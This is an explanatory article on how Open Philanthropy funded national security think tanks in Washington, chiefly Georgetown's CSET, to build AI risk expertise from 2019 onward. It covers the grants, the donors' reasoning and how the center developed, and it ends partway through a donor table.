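# Philanthropic funding of national security think tanks and AI risk expertise in Washington

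## Think tanks, their donors and AI expertise in Washington before 2019

National security think tanks are research organizations, most of them nonprofit, whose staff study defense, intelligence and foreign policy and try to get their findings to the officials who make policy in those areas. From 2019, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) paid for much of the expertise on artificial intelligence that developed in and around these organizations in Washington. It was concerned about catastrophic risk from AI, and it funded the launch of a center at Georgetown University, the expansion of the RAND Corporation's technology work, and fellows in Congress and the federal agencies. People still dispute whether this was a public service or a private party paying to have its own view of AI heard. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how such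 institutions worked, and who paid for them, before 2019.

### What think tanks do and who pays them

The most visible product is the written report, usually with a summary at the front for readers with little time. Arnold and Toner (2021) opened *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Georgetown center, with a typical summary. They wrote that machine learning is fragile, that its failures will become more damaging as it enters cars, hospitals and weapons, and that policymakers can reduce the risk. Much of the remaining work is briefing congressional staff and officials in private and testifying at hearings. When a RAND witness appeared before a House committee in January 2022, RAND (2022) also gave the committee a list of its main contracts with the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security.

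Think tanks also employ people between government posts. One example is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's write-up of its first grant there, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists a founding director who had run the intelligence agencies' research organization, a lead analyst from the CIA, and a senior fellow who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff and students for key roles in the policy community. This function probably matters more than the reports for judging a donor's reach, because a donor who pays a researcher's salary may be training a future official. It is also the hardest part to measure, because much of the communication between researchers and officials is informal or confidential.

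Think tanks get their money from government contracts, companies, foreign governments and foundations, in proportions that vary widely. RAND relies heavily on government contracts. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 show $426.2 million in contracts and grants, with federal agencies supplying 92 percent of the US share. Part of RAND's federal work runs through four "federally funded research and development centers". Departments sponsor these standing bodies to meet long-term needs that their own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. RAND lists the sponsors of its four centers as the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics, and it uses gifts and its endowment for projects too new or too urgent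 for its usual clients.

Donors to a university center such as CSET make their grants to the university, some of the center's fellows are professors who also teach, and no government department is its permanent customer. It can choose its own questions as long as someone is willing to fund a center that does so. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded in 2007, is an independent think tank without the support of a university or federal research center. Such think tanks depend on money from many sources, including corporate sponsors and foundations. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote a report on technological risk for CNAS called *Technology Roulette*, and Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report.

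The terms of the money matter as much as its origin. Project money pays for a specified piece of work. RAND's contracts, for instance, state what the researchers will do, in what stages, and when the customer will have the final report. General support is money that a grantee may spend on any of its work. Some grants fall between the two. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a grant of $2 million over two years to CSET in November 2019 under the heading of general or program support. CSET's staff could decide how to use the money within the program, but the program had a set subject (AI and cybersecurity) and four initial topics. Gifts can also come with conditions. Of the $96.7 million that RAND booked as contributions in fiscal 2025, $71.9 million carried donor restrictions on how, or merely when, it could be spent. General support does leave researchers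 freer to pursue a question wherever it leads, but the donor still decides whether to renew it.

### The donors and their philosophy

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter who has led the couple's philanthropy since 2011. In a late 2025 profile of Tuna, Forbes India reported that the foundation had roughly $10 billion in assets, that Moskovitz himself held another $11 billion, and that the couple had given away more than $4 billion. They give mostly through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants.

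Open Philanthropy, which Tuna spun out of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2017, recommends almost all of the grants that the couple make. Its staff choose causes based on how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether philanthropy can make headway. AI is one of several causes, and global health has received the most money, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium. Other donors have recently joined, committing more than $200 million in 2025, but in the years when the Washington grants began, effectively all of the money came from the couple.

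The ideas behind the tests come from effective altruism, a movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar. One wing of the movement funds cheap, proven interventions such as malaria prevention, and the other works on catastrophes that may never happen but would be enormous if they did. Tuna embraces the ideas but is less keen on the label, which suffered from the movement's ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now in prison. In global health, each dollar has to create as much value as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. No comparable calculation is available for think tanks. When Open Philanthropy explained its first CSET grant, it conceded that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were "currently speculative and poorly understood". The Washington grants therefore depend more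 on the funder's judgment about people and institutions than the malaria grants do.

### Four framings of AI risk

People who worry about AI have different concerns, and those concerns affect which experts and institutions they think are worth funding.

In the accident framing, harm comes mainly from AI systems doing what nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. The remedies are largely technical, such as making systems' inner workings easier to understand and making systems less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. In the misuse framing, harm comes from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, for example by generating fake audio or video for automated phishing attacks. The natural response is to keep powerful capabilities away from such people, perhaps by reviewing research before publication.

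In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the prevailing approach as dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, and argued that this missed a good deal. They added structural risks, in which harm comes from the way AI changes incentives and relations between actors. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made surveillance data so much easier to process that one state could track another's missiles and submarines, the second state would have reason to fear losing its weapons in a first strike, and would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. War would become more likely even though no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one, and the fighting might not involve AI at all.

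The competition framing starts from a different question, which is whether the United States or a rival, chiefly China, leads in AI. The harm to avoid is falling behind. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine-speed operations put American forces at a disadvantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him to illustrate a structural danger, in which rivalry pushes cautious people into accepting unsafe systems. Someone who holds the competition framing can take the same remark as a reason to be ready first. People using the two framings may therefore agree on the facts of an arms race and still draw opposite conclusions.

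A single event can fit several of these categories, so it seems best to treat them as differences of emphasis. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death could therefore also be called a structural failure, or just negligence. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one commenter placed negligence somewhere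 between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

The emphasis still matters because Open Philanthropy's differed from that of its future audience. The funder thought that accidents and structural harms ("emergent effects" such as arms races) were among the most important risks from advanced AI. Drawing on Danzig's report, it also thought that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make those risks much worse.

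### The shortage of technical people

By early 2019 demand for advice on AI was rising fast. Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI, the Pentagon had asked one of its advisory bodies for ethical principles, and committees and other bodies around the world had held dozens of hearings in a year. Few people could give that advice. Congress had closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulators' lack of resources and competence was usually the biggest practical obstacle to changing the incentives that make technology unsafe.

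Some years earlier, staff at the Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker, had come to a similar view of cybersecurity. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) recounts that they found people who knew technology and people who knew policy, but few if any who knew both, and that in places the two groups distrusted each other. Critics of Open Philanthropy's later grants object to the people who filled such a gap and to their views, but do not generally deny that the gap existed.

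However, the diagnosis is a judgment rather than a headcount, and it comes largely from people who were raising or spending money to fix the problem. Even in 2023, after nearly a decade of grants, Informing Change's evaluation listed "still-low demand" for cyber policy graduates among the difficulties. If employers needed such people but were not hiring them, part of the shortage was a lack of paid posts, which a donor could fix by paying salaries but not by training more experts.

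### Two precedents

Foundations had paid for security expertise before. The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain civilian scientists who had helped win World War II. Because Douglas made aircraft, it was poorly suited to employ people who advised the military on them. RAND became a separate nonprofit corporation on May 14, 1948, and took over the Douglas contract on November 1, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*.

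The Ford Foundation supplied the credit that allowed RAND to separate from a contractor, though accounts of the sum differ. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, describes an interest-free loan and a guarantee on a private bank loan that together gave RAND $1 million in operating capital. But Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* puts the interest-free loan alone at $1 million, with the guarantee on top. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* also gives the lower total, so $1 million in all is the safer figure. Ford enlarged the loan in 1952 so that RAND's researchers could branch out into computers, cost analysis and social problems. The Air Force continued to pay for the research.

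Hewlett's Cyber Initiative is the closer model because it aimed to create a field of experts where hardly any existed. In a March 2014 memo to its board, the Hewlett Foundation (2014) proposed spending $4 million a year for five years, using money from a nuclear security program that was winding down. That November it added $45 million for cyber policy centers, split equally between MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The board renewed the initiative in November 2017 at $10 million a year through 2023. The foundation at one point put its total commitment at more than $132 million. Informing Change later counted $163.6 million, including $157 million in 344 grants.

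The foundation deliberately funded institutions and people across the field instead of backing particular policies. With the renewal, it also shifted its think tank funding from "spread bets" to larger, longer and more flexible grants for a few "anchor" organizations. CSET became one of them, alongside the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the R Street Institute. One grantee told the evaluators that the money made it possible to hire people and let them learn the field without having to raise funds immediately.

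Informing Change judged the results good because enrollment in cyber programs had risen, new research groups existed, and some of their researchers had gone on to government posts. Its evaluators relied heavily on interviews with Hewlett's staff, consultants, grantees and fellow funders, who had reasons to think well of the effort. The evaluators also found it difficult to establish how much the think tanks had contributed to policy. Some interviewees saw a downside to Hewlett's dominance, suspecting that its large early grants had kept other funders away by making their money seem unnecessary. The university programs looked likely to outlast Hewlett's exit in 2023, but the evaluators could not say whether the think tanks would have funding.

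## Why an AI risk funder turned to national security institutions

The Hewlett Foundation had wanted more people who understood both technology and policy. Open Philanthropy wanted that too, but it also hoped they would change how security officials thought about risk. In *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) announced CSET's launch grant in a few sentences and pointed readers to a longer account of the reasons. He had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and still runs its AI governance work.

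### The argument for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would demand government action more and more often. It expected governments to respond with large funding decisions or regulation, which could greatly affect both the benefits and the risks of AI, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. A donor in that position has less reason to campaign for a particular law than to make sure that officials can get good advice when they need it. Open Philanthropy considered the need for such advice one of the most important gaps it knew of in the field.

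Open Philanthropy also needed advisers whom officials would believe. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, and sat on the commission Congress created to study AI. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that they respected him. It spoke to them on background and did not name them, so outsiders cannot check what they said.

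Open Philanthropy was looking for more than credibility. It also believed that Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy probably would not have backed a director with the same government record who cared mainly about beating China, even though he would have met every requirement in the argument so far. So the argument has another premise, that the trusted adviser should already take the funder's concerns seriously.

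This premise also helps explain why Open Philanthropy funded a security think tank when a general technology policy center could have advised officials on AI. Security officials' preoccupation with technological superiority worried Open Philanthropy, and it funded a center inside the security world partly because it thought that world was neglecting accidents and arms races. In 2019 its main worry was closer to the opposite of the usual one about falling behind China.

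### Danzig's argument about superiority

Open Philanthropy took this diagnosis from Richard Danzig. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the US military had good reasons to seek superiority over all potential adversaries, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. A technological lead strengthens deterrence, but deterrence only works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it cannot prevent accidents.

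He also argued that pursuing superiority is likely to increase the risk of losing control. The technologies he had in mind, mainly AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems, are complex, opaque and new, and they interact with one another. When the United States develops one, other countries almost always follow soon after, probably with lower safety standards. More systems then interact in more ways, and Americans are exposed to other countries' mistakes, such as the accidental release of a pathogen or an AI system, as well as their own.

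Besides accidents and sabotage, Danzig expected "emergent effects", which arise from a system as a whole and can't be found in any single part. His example was the outbreak of war in 1914. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, describes how railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization put pressure on each side to strike first. Germany's plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him no. Cyber weapons can create similar pressure, because each exploits particular flaws in an enemy's software and its owner may have to use it before the enemy fixes them. Open Philanthropy listed arms races and such "use it or lose it" first strikes as emergent effects that advanced AI might have.

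The Pentagon's usual reassurance was that a human would always make the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this gave little protection and would give less over time. Commanders get most of their information from computers, so they cannot independently check it. If a system wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the power grid to Russia, a human still decides whether to retaliate, and may choose to strike the wrong country. Breaking Defense also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not override it in time, and both of the jet's crew members died.

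Danzig wanted the military to design systems that fail less badly and to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties, much as it had on nuclear weapons.

Danzig conceded that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he described, so his argument is an incomplete guide to how much superiority to pursue. An official can agree that a lead brings more accidents and still think that falling behind would be worse. Open Philanthropy's wording left room for this view, since it objected only to a "single-minded" pursuit, but officials could therefore accept Danzig's argument without changing very much.

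There was some evidence that security insiders would listen. At IARPA, Matheny had written a checklist for new research programs, which Danzig reprinted. It included questions about how long a rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether Americans would regret having developed it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program. A program manager from IARPA and an office director from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were among the CNAS speakers when Danzig launched his report in June 2018. The following April, CNAS (2019) publicized a *Foreign Affairs* article arguing that the perception of an AI race, and the resulting rush to deploy unsafe systems, was a bigger danger than falling behind. Open Philanthropy was therefore backing an existing minority view within the security world, one it had also helped promote by paying for outreach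 on Danzig's report.

### Hits-based giving

Even a funder that accepted all of this might have hesitated to commit $55 million over five years to a brand-new organization. Open Philanthropy's justification was "hits-based giving", an approach that Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had set out in a 2016 essay. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with another that has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. He considered the two equally promising because the expected value of the risky grant is also 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000). A funder who reasons like this can support work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail if success would do enough good.

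Karnofsky thought philanthropy's record supported such bets. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and the conservative donors who spent heavily on a legal movement whose success they could not predict. The second is more relevant to Washington because those donors changed a profession by supporting people and ideas over a long period. Karnofsky said he chose his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

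He also accepted that Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts, or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or "echo chambers". Its program officers would sometimes be friends with the people best placed to receive grants. To limit the damage, staff were to tell decision-makers about their connections and look for the best counterarguments. But since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it supports, so its 2019 account disclosed where Toner used to work but would not have disclosed any friendships behind the grant.

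### The reservations Open Philanthropy listed

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about funding CSET along with its reasons for doing so. It worried that people understood advanced AI so poorly that the center might open before it had anything useful to tell officials. It also worried that CSET might get officials interested in AI and so lead to heavy government involvement, especially regulation, which could be premature and harmful. It trusted the center to communicate carefully.

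The case also depended heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET and its alignment with the center's plans. He left in 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support that August. Its last reservation was that new organizations in general run into problems nobody foresees.

This list omits a danger that follows directly from Danzig's argument. CSET might reinforce the preoccupation with superiority that Open Philanthropy wanted it to correct. The center's first stated goal was to assess technology developments around the world, particularly in countries of interest to US policymakers, and its lead analyst had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's open-source unit. A center that does this work well gives better evidence to officials who already fear falling behind. Perhaps Open Philanthropy discussed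 the problem privately and saw Matheny as the safeguard, which would fit with how closely it tied the grant to him.

### How the reasoning changed

By 2020 the strategy had a historical model, which Muehlhauser described at the start of *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. The collapse of the Soviet Union left more than 27,000 nuclear weapons in a disintegrating state. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on controlling the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

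The foundations may have improved or hastened a program that would have existed anyway. According to a book Carter co-wrote, which Muehlhauser quotes in his own notes, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The story still has an obvious appeal to a funder of think tanks, because a modest amount of foundation money appears to lead through one report and one meeting to a very large reduction in risk. Muehlhauser used the case only to show that technology governance can have a large impact.

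He also said more than Open Philanthropy had in 2019 about the risk of doing harm. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for the funder not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. In his worked example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing almost nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If his example is changed so that half of the 40 percent is a chance of equally large harm, the expected value becomes (0.2 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 0, although the grant is still as likely to have a big effect.

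Karnofsky's illustration included no harmful outcome, although elsewhere in his essay he told staff to consider the worst plausible case. A contributor to the discussion around *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw this omission as a flaw in the analogy with venture capital. A grant can do the world more harm than good, for instance if it intensifies competition between AI labs, whereas a company with limited liability generally cannot be worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much damage it does.

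Given this uncertainty, Muehlhauser favored research, training and institutions over most specific policies. He listed CSET under training and advice, on subjects such as "great power technology competition", and praised Danzig's report as work that had probably helped, if only slightly. This approach is sensible, but it mostly postpones the problem, because the value of such a grant still depends on what well-placed advisers eventually recommend.

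In late 2024, Muehlhauser wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (lukeprog 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*) that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples, which he hedged with "arguably", included US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also thought that frontier AI companies needed substantial regulation, whereas the fear in 2019 had been of premature regulation. Another forum member, Habryka, replied that his best guess, which he did not hold confidently, was that these efforts had done more harm than good overall. The export controls in particular seemed to him to be helping to drive an escalating arms race between the United States and China. If so, one of the successes Muehlhauser named contributed to the kind of emergent effect that Open Philanthropy had hoped better advice would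 prevent. Neither offered much evidence, and the exchange did not settle the matter.

The funder's leaders moved closer to the security mainstream in 2025. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI" over authoritarian countries. Their list of concerns began with extreme misuse, such as the design of bioweapons, followed by loss of control over AI agents and rapid changes that could cause inadvertent escalation in a crisis. In 2019 the funder had warned about the pursuit of superiority, and now it endorsed a version of that goal. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a government can try to keep a lead while taking care over accidents. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that AI's geopolitical importance had grown since the release of ChatGPT, but that they had always expected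 intense economic and military competition.

After Open Philanthropy changed its name, Cari Tuna's remarks were closer to the original concern. She told Forbes India that early accidents had led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful regulation at the start could have prevented those accidents. She thought managing the risks of AI would require coordination between companies and between countries. Her remarks still focused on accidents but drew a different lesson about timing, since Open Philanthropy had feared in 2019 that regulation would come too soon.

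### What would have counted against the bet

Hits-based giving makes any one grant hard to judge, because a funder that expects many of its grants to fail can explain away any single failure. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a forum post, suggests looking at the whole portfolio instead. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* gave protein design, housing reform and campaigns for cage-free eggs as examples of the funder's successes, and gene drives against malaria and advocacy for pandemic preparedness as examples of bets that had not yet succeeded. No AI policy grant, including any to CSET, appears in either group, but the omission proves little because these are only examples.

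The separate steps of the 2019 argument are easier to test. The forecast that demands for government action would grow could have proved wrong if officials had lost interest in AI, but they did not. The claim that advice matters would be wrong if officials would have made much the same decisions without CSET, and the Nunn-Lugar story is open to the same doubt. Resolving that doubt would take detailed evidence about particular decisions, such as who proposed a measure and what officials were planning before they heard the proposal.

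The most demanding test is whether the officials who read CSET's work and hired its staff came to give more weight to accidents and arms races, as they should have if Open Philanthropy was right about the security world. CSET did publish on accidents, including the brief by Arnold and Toner, but that does not show that anyone's priorities changed. If the center became influential mainly by helping officials compete with China, the grant would look like a success to anyone counting testimony and government jobs, but it could still have failed, or even done harm, by the reasoning that justified it.

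Open Philanthropy did not publish a test of this kind in 2019. Its listed goals for CSET were to assess technology, write for policymakers and train people, and the center could have achieved them all while officials remained no less preoccupied with superiority. Coefficient Giving now says that it will not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, and that its staff forecast the odds of success and track the results. Any such forecasts for CSET would show whether the funder expected the center to change how officials thought about risk or only to become a well-regarded think tank.

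## How Georgetown's CSET was founded and funded

### The launch grant and the founding team

Planning for CSET began in 2018, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Open Philanthropy recommended the $55 million launch grant in January 2019, and Georgetown announced it on February 28. The grant averaged $11 million a year over five years. The title of Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. center on artificial intelligence policy comes to Georgetown* must refer to the center's budget, because the center started with two people, according to CSET's five-year report (2023).

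Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was large compared with its earlier ones, and said this was partly because a new center needs a long commitment. Experienced officials would probably not have left secure jobs for an organization funded for only a year or two.

Five of the eight founders whom Open Philanthropy named had held national security posts in government: Matheny, William Hannas, Michael Sulmeyer, Dewey Murdick and Jamie Baker. Hannas had been a China specialist at the CIA, and Sulmeyer had been a cyber official at the Pentagon. Murdick, the director of data science, had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security and a program manager at IARPA. Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council (NSC) staff and then spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces. Of the other three, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy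 and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing, Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who wrote about cybersecurity and statecraft, and Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had been a consultant to government agencies.

Besides holding government posts, Matheny had worked for many years in global health, contributed to a World Bank publication on which diseases to control first, and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy cited this history as evidence that he shared its outlook.

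The center's three goals were to assess technology, write for policymakers and train people for policy jobs. Because of the third goal, losing good staff to the government could count as a success.

Hewlett became the second sizable donor that November with its $2 million for the CyberAI program. The money was for a new team, and Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists the team's first four subjects: an introduction to AI and cybersecurity, the use of AI in attacks, its use in defense, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations. The last was a more explicit commitment to studying accidents than any of the three goals attached to the launch grant.

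### The later grants and the competing totals

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, when it still named Matheny as CSET's leader. A larger renewal followed in August, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives its amount and term. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program also made a smaller grant for a study of "dual-use" research in the biosciences, meaning research that people could also use to do harm.

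| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch of the center |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | None stated | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| Undated, listed as following the August 2021 grant | $3,330,000 | Three years | Project on dual-use research in the biosciences |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

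None of these amounts matches the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. CSET said its main funder had agreed to the increase, which brought the total to "more than $100 million" for 2019 to 2025. CSET probably combined the general support ($38.92 million) with the biosecurity project ($3.33 million), which makes $42.25 million. The match between the sums is the only evidence that the two grants belonged to one agreement. CSET's total is correct either way, because the three grants other than the biosecurity one come to $101.92 million.

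Two other published figures also fit this reading. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* puts the increase over the launch grant at more than $50 million, which matches the sum of the $8 million and the $42.25 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021. That equals $55 million plus $42 million, so the newspaper seems to have missed the January 2021 grant. It also counted the whole amount as received by 2021, although the August money was to be spread over three years. $105 million is the better figure for what Open Philanthropy committed.

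If CSET had spent that money evenly over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, it would have spent about $15 million a year. Hewlett, the second donor, gave $2 million, less than 2 percent of what Open Philanthropy committed.

### The renewal after Matheny left

Matheny left before the August renewal. CSET tweeted on March 8, 2021, that he was joining the White House, and Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) lists him in senior technology posts at the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The dean of Georgetown's foreign service school credited him with building "a major player" in a few years, in a note to staff quoted in an article CSET reproduced. Murdick became interim director and was permanent director by August.

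Open Philanthropy had said that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider. Five months after he left, it made its second-largest grant to the center. Good Ventures recorded the decision in two short paragraphs that don't give a reason for it or mention Matheny.

The only public explanation for the grant comes from CSET, which received it. CSET's announcement called the money a vote of confidence in its work and in the policy outcomes that had followed. *CSET receives 42 million grant set to self fund through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, quotes Murdick calling the first grant "basically a risk" and this one "validation funding". Tessa Baker told the paper that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission written into the grant agreement. Both had an interest in interpreting the grant this way, and neither spoke as a participant in Open Philanthropy's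 deliberations.

It seems at least partly right, because Open Philanthropy had promised only to reconsider, not to withdraw, and it already knew Murdick, who replaced Matheny. In 2019 it had praised the founding team as a group for its ability to give "safety-conscious advice", and had listed Murdick first after Matheny. Toner was also still at CSET. Matheny had left for the kind of job CSET was supposed to prepare people for, so a funder that wanted attentive advisers in government may have counted his departure as a success for the grant.

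The timing supports the same conclusion. In August 2021 the launch grant still had more than two years to run, so CSET was not at risk of closing, and Open Philanthropy could have observed Murdick for another year before deciding. Either it was already satisfied with him or it had begun planning the expansion while Matheny was in charge. The second explanation is plausible because Open Philanthropy made the January grant two months before Matheny left.

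So Open Philanthropy probably did reconsider in private and decided in CSET's favor, but its reasons are harder to guess. It may have judged that Murdick took accidents and arms races as seriously as Matheny had, or that CSET's standing in Washington was by then reason enough to fund it. The decision to renew fits either explanation.

### What the money bought

By the summer of 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. According to The Hoya, over 70 Georgetown students had worked on them as research assistants. Former employees held jobs at the NSC, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, Congress and other parts of the government, and some current employees were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch. (Buchanan was on loan to the White House.)

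CSET also listed official bodies that had cited its research, including the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI. The commission's use of CSET's research is weaker evidence of the center's standing with outsiders than the other citations, because Matheny served on the commission while he ran CSET.

Murdick thought the form of the money mattered as much as the amount. He called CSET's model unique among think tanks because researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. That was somewhat overstated, since Hewlett had been making long, flexible grants to other think tanks for years. But general support on this scale let CSET build things that few customers would have commissioned. One was a translation service, which by the end of 2023 had translated 510 foreign documents into English,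 most of them from Chinese, and released 192 to the public. Others were a map of the world's scientific research and a tool for exploring the computer chip supply chain. The same funding supported CSET's early chip research, which contributed to the debate on export controls.

CSET passed on some of the money through its Foundational Research Grants program, which paid outside researchers to work on technical questions, such as how to make increasingly general AI systems operate as intended. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit with one of these grants, arranged a test in which the AI company Anthropic let the British government examine a proprietary model without revealing confidential details. This work is closer to Open Philanthropy's original concern about accidents than most of what CSET published for security officials.

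The center kept growing for a while after the renewal. In 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and had published more than 250 reports since its founding. CSET also claimed more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" that year, but about half of these were press interviews or quotations. The rest were over 300 briefings and eight testimonies. Its count of over 100 analyses for the year includes some 50 blog posts and commentaries. For 2024, CSET reported more than 80 pieces of analysis and hundreds of briefings.

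These measures of activity show that Open Philanthropy funded an institution that became large, busy and well connected, which not every new think tank does. They also fit the three stated goals quite well, but they can't show whether officials decided anything differently as a result.

### CSET under Toner

Murdick left in 2025. Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, became interim executive director on September 2, according to CSET's *Helen Toner named interim executive director*. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. Open Philanthropy also disappeared from CSET's list of annual donors in 2025.

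She described her staff as a "50-person team" in an interview that CSET summarized in *Helen Toner wants to be the people’s voice in the AI safety*. If she was counting the same way as the 2023 report, CSET has shrunk by about a fifth since then and is back to roughly its 2021 size.

In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner set out the priorities from a review of the center's strategy. CSET would do more to analyze the American and Chinese technology sectors, continue studying how the United States can adopt AI responsibly for national security, and build Project ATLAS, a new tool for extracting information from scientific papers. It would also expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. A closed workshop in the summer of 2025 had already covered one such question, the automation of AI research by AI systems. Toner thought this subject was central to discussions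 among AI insiders but largely absent from policy debate.

Much of the rest of the report covers competition with China. One team examined nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts related to AI, and CSET held a conference on the results, with the chairman of the House China committee as the main speaker. Another team tracks China's acquisition of foreign technology and its pursuit of artificial general intelligence. CSET called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The keynote speaker was Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, who joined CSET's new advisory board in October.

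A donor who hoped CSET would push AI accidents up the security agenda would find less sign of that in its latest structure than in its earlier one. In 2023, one of its five lines of research, Assessment, dealt with how AI systems fail and how to test them. None of the seven teams in the 2025 report has that name or that sole purpose. Some of this work may have moved to other teams. The governance team published work on how AI causes harm, and in 2024 the team that studies military uses of AI wrote about automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much.

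### Who pays for CSET now

Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that CSET would diversify its funding. The donor list in CSET's *Funding Policy* as of September 2026 is much longer than the one from 2023. The list appears to add up each donor's gifts over the years, because the McGovern Foundation moved to a higher band between the 2023 and 2024 lists.

| Size of gifts | Donors |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Open Philanthropy |
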